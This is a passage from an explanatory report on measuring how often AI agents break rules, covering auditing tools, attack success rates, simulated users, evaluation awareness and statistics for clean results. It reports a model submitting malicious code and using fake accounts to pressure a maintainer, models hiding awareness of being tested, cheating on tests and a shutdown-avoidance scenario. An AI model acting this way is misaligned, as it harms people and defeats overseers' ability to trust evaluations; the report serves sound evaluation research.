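This result is encouraging, but the contrast between the targets was large, and the same method may miss smaller differences. The contrast also covers only refusals. In the running case, an agent could refuse every malicious request and still delete records to finish a legitimate job on time. The developer would need to compare a different pair of targets, perhaps its own agent and a copy trained to ignore approval rules.

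For the second requirement, Gautam and colleagues varied the target, auditor and judge and calculated partial eta squared for each:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each figure has its own denominator, so the three are not shares of one total (they add up to 1.05). The target mattered most, but changing the auditor or the judge also moved the scores considerably. The target's lead was less certain when the researchers left out the abliterated copies, as a buyer choosing between ordinary models would. The figures were then 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, and the intervals for the target and the auditor overlapped slightly.

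To test stability, the researchers measured how far the average of fewer runs typically fell from the average of all ten. For safe targets, the gap shrank from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They concluded that ten runs are enough to make scores stable to within about one point.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs being tested are also part of the ten-run average used as the reference. Leaving out one run moves the ten-run average by exactly a ninth of the distance between that run and the average. So if each subset contains nine different runs, the error at nine runs must be a ninth of the error at one, whatever the tool measures, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.92. The distance between a ten-run average and the average of a very large number of runs would be a more useful measure of error. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, that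 distance is about a third of 8.3, or 2.8 points. These figures are for single scenarios, and an average over many scenarios would vary less.

### Choosing the judge and the auditor

The researchers also checked the smaller judges against GPT-5, counting how often a judge gave a mild rating or a pass to a transcript that GPT-5 had put in one of the two most severe categories. The smallest judge did this for 44% of those transcripts and the two largest local judges for about 10%. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in this way 4% of the time. The 44% is a good reason to reject the smallest judge, but the larger judges did not necessarily catch 90% of real failures. No people labelled the transcripts, so these figures leave out any failure that GPT-5 also missed.

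A judge's strictness matters less when a developer only compares two targets' scores, because a harsh judge lowers both. Gautam and colleagues did not measure how much of the judge's effect cancels out this way. They consider the choice of auditor more important than the choice of judge, because different auditors change the differences between targets as well as the overall level of the scores.

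A weak auditor doesn't press models hard enough to reveal the differences between them, but a very strong one can also hide those differences. When GPT-5 played the auditor, the safe models' scores fell into a narrow band. An exam so hard that everybody fails has the same problem. The strongest auditor may therefore be a good choice for finding failures but not for comparing two versions of an agent.

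### Why the score does not certify a model

All of the validation used the same eight scenarios, because testing many sets would have taken too much computing time. The three requirements therefore cannot show whether another eight scenarios would have changed the result.

A further experiment by the same researchers suggests that the choice of scenarios strongly affects how models compare. With the same judge, Qwen3.5 27B led Gemma 3 27B by 62 points on three English sets of scenarios but by 16 points on four Norwegian ones. The Qwen models did better in English than in Norwegian at every size tested, while the Gemma models did better in Norwegian. The sets also differed in subject, so language may not explain the whole gap.

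Gautam and colleagues state that SimpleAudit can support a claim that one target scores higher than another with a particular instrument, but not that a model is safe or fit for deployment, or that the scenarios cover every hazard. Meeting their requirements shows that the score responds to the target, but not that the scenarios represent the agency's work, which only people who know that work can judge.

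Their case study gives another reason not to treat a better score as proof of safety. On 36 Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored higher than the Gemma 3 model of the same size (43.7 against 37.6), but 15.3% of its results were in the most severe category. On the language scenarios, Borealis had more of these severe results than Gemma, even though its average was slightly higher.

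The researchers then applied the three requirements to Petri. Of its 38 standard behaviours, 13 never appeared in the transcripts, and only 14 varied clearly with the target's safety or size. The score for "concerning" behaviour met all three requirements, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The score for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended strongly on the target, but its AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.83, so it was measuring something other than safety. The score for "admirable" behaviour depended at least as much on the judge as on the target. A developer that averaged all 38 scores would mix useful ones with ones that fail the requirements.

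### Attack success rates from different instruments

An attack success rate is the share of attacks, or more often of harmful goals, that the evaluator counts as successful. It depends heavily on the prompts, not only on the target model. In *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025), one judge scored the same version of GPT-4o on about a dozen sets of prompts. The rates ranged from 0% on a set of plain human-written questions to 82% on the hardest model-generated set.

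Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition because they give the methods different numbers of attempts. In one comparison, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and another, called GCG, on 31%. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each prompt and selected the most promising, while GCG produced one. If a prompt works 1% of the time, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

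Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B with no special attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of that attack's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

The same arithmetic applies to rollbacks. If the agent gives in to 1% of attempts, an auditor with one attempt per scenario will report about 1%, and an auditor with ten independent attempts will report about 9.6%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the second is the chance that at least one of ten does. A developer could therefore make its agent look nearly ten times safer by turning rollbacks off.

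An estimate can also be inaccurate because the test items are wrong. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's ten prompts on political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would appear very unsafe, mostly because it answered questions it was allowed to answer.

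Judge errors can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both targets. In one example, two targets each comply with half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. It makes more false alarms on one target and more misses on the other, so the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

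They exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find an example rather than measure a rate. They don't rule out all comparisons of rates either. To compare two versions of its agent, the developer should use the same scenarios, number of attempts and definition of a forbidden action for both, and check the judge on both. The sessions will still differ, because the auditor reacts to what each version does. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for an auditor that is better at manipulating one version than the other.

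### Comparing simulated users with real ones

An auditor given a vague scenario often fills in the missing details implausibly. Anthropic found that its auditor invented unlikely events, so it added specific names, places and background to the scenarios. It also added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target receives it and returns any that seem implausible to be rewritten.

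To measure realism, Kissane and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from a person's actual use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked it to identify the audit. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly. It would be 50% if the judge could not tell the transcripts apart at all.

The scenarios resemble the forbidden-action test. The target had to fix a program that could not pass one of its tests, and the simulated user explicitly forbade it from changing the tests. With standard Petri, the win rate was 4.6%, so the judge nearly always spotted the audit. When the researchers gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and code to work from, the win rate rose to 32.8%.

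The greater realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the task. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 50 audits in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. The judge could also still identify most of the audits, and a target might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a session is real.

Conversation seems harder to imitate than code. Kissane and colleagues failed to make chat-based audits more realistic. In companion work, a model trained to write like real chatbot users produced single messages that were hard to distinguish from human ones, but giving the auditor this model did not improve whole audits. A simulated user has to stay believable over many turns.

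These comparisons show whether a simulated user leaves recognisable traces, but not whether it causes the same failures as a person. To test this, the developer in the running case could give the same jobs to office workers and simulated managers, then compare how often and why the agent breaks a rule with each group. Suppose both groups produced violations in 1.2% of sessions, but the workers mostly caused them by giving vague instructions and the simulated managers by bullying. The matching rates would then be a coincidence, and a new version that resisted bullying would lower the violation rate in simulation without helping the workers.

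### Using real software and real records

Evaluators can also simulate less. Dish, an add-on to Petri from Meridian Labs and AISI, runs the target inside the actual product's software, with its real standing instructions and tools. The auditor still plays the user but doesn't have to invent the rest of the product. The developer in the running case already has such software, so it has little reason to let the auditor make up a delete command.

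The developer could also replay real jobs by restoring the files as they were when an employee made a request and giving the same request to the new agent. This preserves the mix of ordinary work that a collection of revealing scenarios lacks. But the employee's later messages were replies to the old agent, so they may make no sense once the new agent does something different. A model then has to play the employee. Stopping the replay after a few steps avoids this but misses any violation that takes longer to develop.

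Because violations are rare in ordinary work, the developer would probably want to add sessions in which earlier agents broke a rule or came close, and exclude those sessions when estimating the overall rate.

AISI used a related method after a serious incident in July 2026. According to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cyber evaluation and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI then built simulated copies of the original evaluation and varied them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in the copies as well, and that models from other companies gave similar results. The developer could do the same with any violation a customer reports to learn whether it was a rare event or something the agent does regularly.

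### When the target suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, in which the target recognizes or suspects that it is being tested, is now very common. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The 96% does not show that the model was certain, that the suspicion changed its behaviour, or that it can tell tests from real work. The last of these also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. Someone who suspects every unexpected phone call of being a scam will catch every scam, but can't tell scams from genuine calls. Kissane and colleagues found that two much older models voiced such a suspicion about roughly 1% of harmful requests from real users. The rate for Mythos 5.2 could be far higher.

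Given this finding, evaluators cannot assume that the target mistook the test for real use. The few remaining sessions are not enough to show how it behaves when unsuspecting. If the developer's agent voiced no suspicion in only 4% of 4,000 sessions, that would leave 160. Even if the agent broke the rule at a rate of 1% in such sessions, there would be about a 20% chance of finding no violation among the 160. Those sessions would also be unusual, since an agent is least likely to suspect a test when the job is dull and nothing tempts it to break a rule.

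A target's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a system capable of deception could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once deployed. But a target may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

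For this reason they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the target's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that deletes real records in the mistaken belief that they are fake has still deleted them. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the agent suspects a simulation, because it may behave well in general or only when it expects somebody to check.

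Ivanov, a researcher who designs such tests, argues that it would be acceptable for models to suspect a test during real use, as long as they cannot tell tests from real use. Test results would then also describe behaviour outside tests. The July incident shows a danger in such suspicion, because Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones and acted on the mistake. Constant suspicion would be safe only in a model that behaves well whether or not it believes the consequences are real. Anthropic asks for this property, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

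### How developers respond

Developers have mainly tried to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic reports that rewriting Petri's scenarios and adding the realism filter together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. This is a relative drop, for example from 40% of sessions to about 21%. It counts only awareness that the target model put into words.

Counting how often models say they are being tested is an increasingly poor measure of whether they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Ivanov likewise found that Petri's changes effectively reduced stated awareness, but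 that models could still recognise the transcripts as tests when asked.

Developers can fix an implausible user or a badly faked tool result, but sometimes the situation itself reveals the test, and better software cannot change that. When Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown, using real instructions and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real instructions and tools to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests.

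A less obvious trap can also be easier to miss. After the changes to Petri, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among mundane material. The developer should therefore count how many agents reached the forbidden folder before treating a lower violation rate as an improvement in safety.

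A second response is to compare test results with records of real use. If the agent breaks an approval rule in 0.1% of simulated clean-up jobs but in 1% of similar jobs at the first few customers, the simulation is missing something, whether or not awareness is the cause. The comparison must cover the same kind of job and use the same definition of a violation. It also helps little before the first release, when the only records come from older agents or the developer's own staff.

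Neither approach shows whether suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema makes this criticism of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during audits and scored how far awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The trend is clear, but awareness could make a choice safer or more reckless, and cheema finds little in the published results about the direction or size of the effect.

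The same uncertainty has led to a disagreement about the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but differ on why newer models behaved better. Their training could have improved, or they could have realised they were being evaluated. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect better behaviour outside tests.

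To help separate the two, the developer could run its agent through identical jobs with and without an obvious sign of a test, such as a folder named "evaluation", and compare the violation rates. If the agent broke the rule in 1% of sessions without the sign and 0.5% with it, the developer would need about 4,700 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent already suspected a test in nearly every session, adding the sign would change very little, and equal rates would not show that suspicion has no effect on its behavior.

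Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also alter that activity, which is called steering. They find the pattern that accompanies the model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress it and rerun the same sessions. If violations become more common, the good behaviour may have depended on the suspicion. Suppression can disturb the model in other ways, so the researchers need a control in which they suppress an unrelated pattern equally strongly. Apollo Research points to the use of steering in the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and argues that outside evaluators need this access too.

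## How much a clean result can prove

Suppose the developer has checked its instrument in all these ways, then runs 4,000 sessions and finds no forbidden action. This is a clean result, an evaluation in which nobody found a failure. The agent may still break the rule occasionally, so the developer needs to know how high the true violation rate could be.

### The rule of three

If the agent takes a forbidden action in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, 4,000 sessions would all be clean only 2% of the time. If p is 0.01%, the rate of the rare failure in the earlier examples, all 4,000 would more likely than not be clean.

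The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n sessions would have a 5% chance of producing a clean result. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 4,000 sessions, the bound is 0.075%. If customers run a million sessions a month, the developer cannot rule out 750 forbidden actions in that month.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations, and gave 3/n as the maximum risk when n is above 30.

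### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A developer may also compare two specific possibilities, such as an unsafe agent that breaks the rule in 1% of sessions and an acceptable one that breaks it in 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result if the agent is unsafe, divided by the chance of the same result if the agent is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before the test that the agent is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the developer thought the two possibilities equally likely and the ratio is 0.5, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%.

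For a clean result, both chances follow from the formula above. With p_u as the failure rate of the unsafe system and p_s as that of the acceptable one, Kaur obtains:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

If two kinds of system fail on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the system being tested is the kind that fails more often. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 50% suspicion to about 44%. When failures are this rare, a clean result is weak evidence because both kinds of system would probably pass.

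Kaur calculated how many independent clean trials would reduce the odds by a given factor, assuming that the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one:

| Unsafe failure rate | Odds fall by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start even, the last column shows what the developer needs.

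Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve those odds if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. For failures this rare, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, carrying 1.4 times as much evidence at a 1% unsafe rate and 520 prompts. The comparison is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable system. In 520 prompts, the unsafe system would fail about five times and the acceptable one between two and three times, so even a single failure is more likely to come from the acceptable system. By Kaur's formulas, with 520 prompts, a single failure favours the unsafe system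 but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

### Why discrimination matters more than attack success

A fixed set of prompts is a weak test for rare failures because even an unsafe agent handles nearly every prompt correctly. A skilled attacker can learn more from each trial. Kaur extends the formula to attackers by replacing the two failure rates with the attacker's chances of success against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one.

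Suppose an attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the developer's agent, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur measures this in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark on which unsafe systems fail 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones fail 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

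An attacker that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system provides no evidence when it fails, because failure is equally likely either way. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five clean trials provide 2.92 bits, less than one trial by the discriminating attacker. A reader who sees only an attack success rate cannot tell these attackers apart. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, not from any real attack.

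To measure discrimination, the developer needs a fair number of reference agents that it knows to be unsafe and a fair number that it knows to be acceptable. If the attacker beat nine of ten unsafe agents and one of ten acceptable ones, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 56% and 45%. An unsafe agent would then be about 0.8 times as likely as an acceptable one to produce a clean trial, instead of 0.11 times. The reference agents may also be unrepresentative, since an agent deliberately trained to break rules could be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

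When an attacker adapts, the whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the framework to its own advantage.

### Cheap runs and effective sample size

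Automation makes it easy to run thousands of sessions, but they are often variations on a few scenarios. If an agent has refused 99 times to delete a payroll folder, a hundredth refusal adds little information about whether it would delete an email archive.

Statisticians describe this overlap with the within-scenario correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies a correction from survey research, which it traces to Kish in 1965. With m runs of each scenario:

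effective sample size = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 30.7, so the 10,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 326 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.9%.

The formula describes how clustering affects the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that putting its result into a formula for independent trials, as this calculation does, gives only a rough guide. The same correlation can arise from different patterns of failure. If 3% of scenarios lead to a failure in about 30% of runs and the others never do, the bound is about 0.9%, as calculated. If failure rates vary more smoothly between scenarios, as in the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, the bound is about 0.3%. Unless the developer has evidence about the pattern, it should report 0.9%, because that is about as high as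 the bound can go for this correlation.

A correlation of 0.3 is near the low end of the values reported in two studies. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. The correlations ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty. At 0.774, the developer's 10,000 runs would be worth about 129 independent runs, and the bound would be 2.3%. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines the people that language models name in their answers, a correlation of 0.258 reduced 2,400 runs to an effective 407. Neither study measured rule-breaking, so the developer would have to estimate the correlation for its own test. It would need data from earlier agents, because a clean result contains no failures from which to estimate the correlation.

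For the same number of runs, more scenarios are much better than more repeats:

| How the developer divides 10,000 runs | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 1,000 runs each | 33 | 9% |
| 100 scenarios, 100 runs each | 326 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 10 runs each | 2,703 | 0.11% |
| 10,000 scenarios, one run each | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Anthropic's September audit ran about two sessions per scenario, which is close to the most efficient ratio. At the same correlation, its 4,100 sessions would provide about as much information as 3,200 independent ones. However, scenarios with different text are not necessarily independent. If a model wrote all 10,000 scenarios from the same 50 ideas, they would also be clustered by idea.

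Testing new wordings can still reveal risks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked a model to rewrite harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. Thousands of clean runs with the original wording would not have revealed the higher risk.

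Repeating the same request also has some value. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts per request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

A report should state what it counts as a trial. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test of an automated evaluator produced no false alarms on 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gives 54 trials and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The lower figure is justified only if a component's results under different conditions are independent. Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts but had sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers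 cannot work out what share of the answers was harmful, though that share matters because users receive individual answers.

### When more clean sessions stop helping

Even a large and varied test may be unable to reveal a failure, for example because of a lenient judge or a suspicious agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a problem, whether or not the agent is safe. The chance of a clean result then becomes 0.05 + 0.95(1 − p)^n. With an unsafe rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, this changes the likelihood ratio considerably:

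| Clean sessions | Ratio if the test is certainly sound | Ratio with a 5% chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 3,500 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.89 |

Given the 5% doubt, 10,000 clean sessions are weaker evidence of safety than 1,000. Even an acceptable agent would break the rule about five times in 10,000 sessions, so a perfect record suggests that the test is faulty. If an acceptable agent never broke the rule, more clean sessions would not raise the ratio, but they could never lower it below 0.05.

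Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same pattern when they studied safety software for a nuclear power plant. They considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that successes tended to cluster. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessors' confidence in the software rose towards certainty if they ignored that possibility, but rose and then fell towards zero if they took it into account. The fall to zero is a worst case, because Salako and Zhao use the most pessimistic beliefs that fit each assessor's stated views. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much smaller if the assessor thinks the software might contain no faults.

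More clean sessions cannot remove this doubt, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes this point about test generators that never produce the inputs on which a system fails, and adds that a few failures during testing can help. In the running case, the developer could run one of its unsafe reference agents through the same sessions. If the instrument catches that agent, the scenarios and the judge are probably sound, at least for that kind of violation.

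Such a control does much less to rule out an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Kaur points out that if a target settles on one policy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, all the sessions together, however many are run, can provide no more evidence than that single choice.

A judge that misses only some failures is easier to correct for, because the developer can divide the upper bound on the failure rate by the judge's sensitivity. The bound from 4,000 clean sessions rises from 0.075% to 0.09% if the sensitivity is 83%, and to nearly 0.4% if it is 20%.

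All of these bounds apply only to the mix of sessions in the test. If the agent breaks rules only during year-end accounting and no scenario includes it, a clean result sets no limit on how often customers will see a violation. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. That difference is partly intentional, since ordinary users seldom ask for help with crimes. Kaur also had no collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

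### The choice of hypotheses

The likelihood ratio also depends on which failure rate the developer considers acceptable. To halve the odds that an agent fails 1% of the time, the developer needs 69 clean trials if an acceptable agent never fails, 138 if it fails 0.5% of the time, and 687 if it fails 0.9% of the time. A developer could therefore make the same clean result look stronger by choosing acceptable and unacceptable rates that are further apart. It should choose both rates before the test, based on the harm that customers could tolerate.

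The developer could instead consider every possible failure rate, but it would then need to say how plausible each rate was before testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to express no opinion can lead to conflicting advice when no failures have been observed. If the developer treats all rates as equally likely, 4,000 clean sessions lead it to expect about 250 violations per million sessions. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 125 per million. The upper bound avoids this problem, but it doesn't estimate the rate.

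### Whether adaptive search escapes the limit

Kaur's limit assumes that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, and Kaur names adaptive search as the development most likely to overturn it. Several recent methods have found failures with fewer trials than that, though so far only in narrow settings.

Most methods for estimating how often a rare failure occurs use importance sampling. Researchers build an altered copy of the model that produces the failure more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues made such copies by steering the models' internal activity. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of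 around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the copy to produce the event while penalising it for moving too far from the original. In one set of tests, a small model, GPT-2, wrote 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and the event was the appearance of one particular token. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, whereas direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Direct sampling would also have used more than 800 times as much computation, even when the computation for training the copy is counted.

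The error also stayed roughly stable as events became rarer, down to one in a billion. This is the kind of result Kaur said would move the limit, at least for simple events in short texts. For events that required three tokens in any order, the largest saving in computation was only about elevenfold, and direct sampling took less computation for the more common of these events.

The main danger is that the altered copy does not learn to produce one of the possible failures. Suppose the agent can destroy records either by deleting them or by moving them to a folder that the system empties each night. If the copy learns only to delete them, the estimate will leave out the second route. Yang and colleagues caution that their check on the quality of the sample can give a good result even when this happens.

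In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure without altering the model. Their method pauses the model partway through writing many answers, copies the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure, and drops some of the others. It adjusts each answer's weight so that the copying does not inflate the estimate. They proved that the estimate is correct on average, however badly the method chooses which answers to copy, but a single run can still miss the failure entirely.

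A zero from one of these methods is therefore different from a clean result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes estimators that return zero for the rarest events even though the true probability is above zero. The rule of three cannot give an upper bound in that case, because the samples are not independent trials of the original model. In the paper's experiments on very small models, the best method depended on which errors were penalized more. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized heavily, which is probably the right penalty for a release decision.

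Most of these methods require access to a model's internal workings, which the developer in the running case has for its agent. But these studies estimated how often a model produces a particular output, not how often an agent breaks a rule during a long session with tools. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by adding a simulated user, but the estimate would then also depend on how realistic that user was. Even a precise estimate for one request would not cover the other requests customers make.

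## Predicted risk scores

Customers will send the agent requests that nobody has tested, and the worst failures may never have happened anywhere. If the developer wants a number for these cases, it has to predict one. It can do this in three ways:

| Kind of prediction | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures from a small test | The agent's chance of failing on each request in a sample | Its chance of failing on the worst of, say, a million requests |
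| A new system from earlier ones | Earlier systems' scores, transcripts or conversations with users | The new system's ability or failure rate |
| Real-world harm from a risk model | Estimates of each step towards the harm, from experts or from models imitating experts | Expected losses per year, or the chance of a disaster |

The developer can eventually compare the first two with what happened, but may not be able to do this for the third, because the harm has never occurred.

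### Forecasting the worst request

An ordinary test runs a request once and records whether the agent failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures the chance that each request produces the failure. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 attempts at one job and once in a million at another will probably pass a single run of both, even though it is 1,000 times more likely to break the rule on the first.

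Their method takes the pattern among the riskiest requests in a small test and extends it to a larger deployment:

1. Draw a sample of requests from the same source as the requests in deployment.
2. Measure each request's failure probability, p.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the highest score has a rarity of about one in 1,000, the second highest about two in 1,000, and so on.
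5. Fit a straight line to the ten points, extend it to the rarity that matters in deployment, such as one in a million, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the highest values roughly follow such a line.

Suppose one job in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. As powers of ten these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when the number of jobs grew tenfold. A straight line on this scale means that it keeps shrinking by a quarter:

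| Number of jobs | Failure probability of the worst job |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

The developer should then expect a million jobs to include one on which the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time. Together, all the jobs rarer than one in 1,000 would produce about three forbidden actions per million sessions, and the test probably included none of those jobs.

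To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with each query meant to extract instructions for making the substance. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

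The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method therefore usually does well but sometimes fails badly, though even the bad misses were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny.

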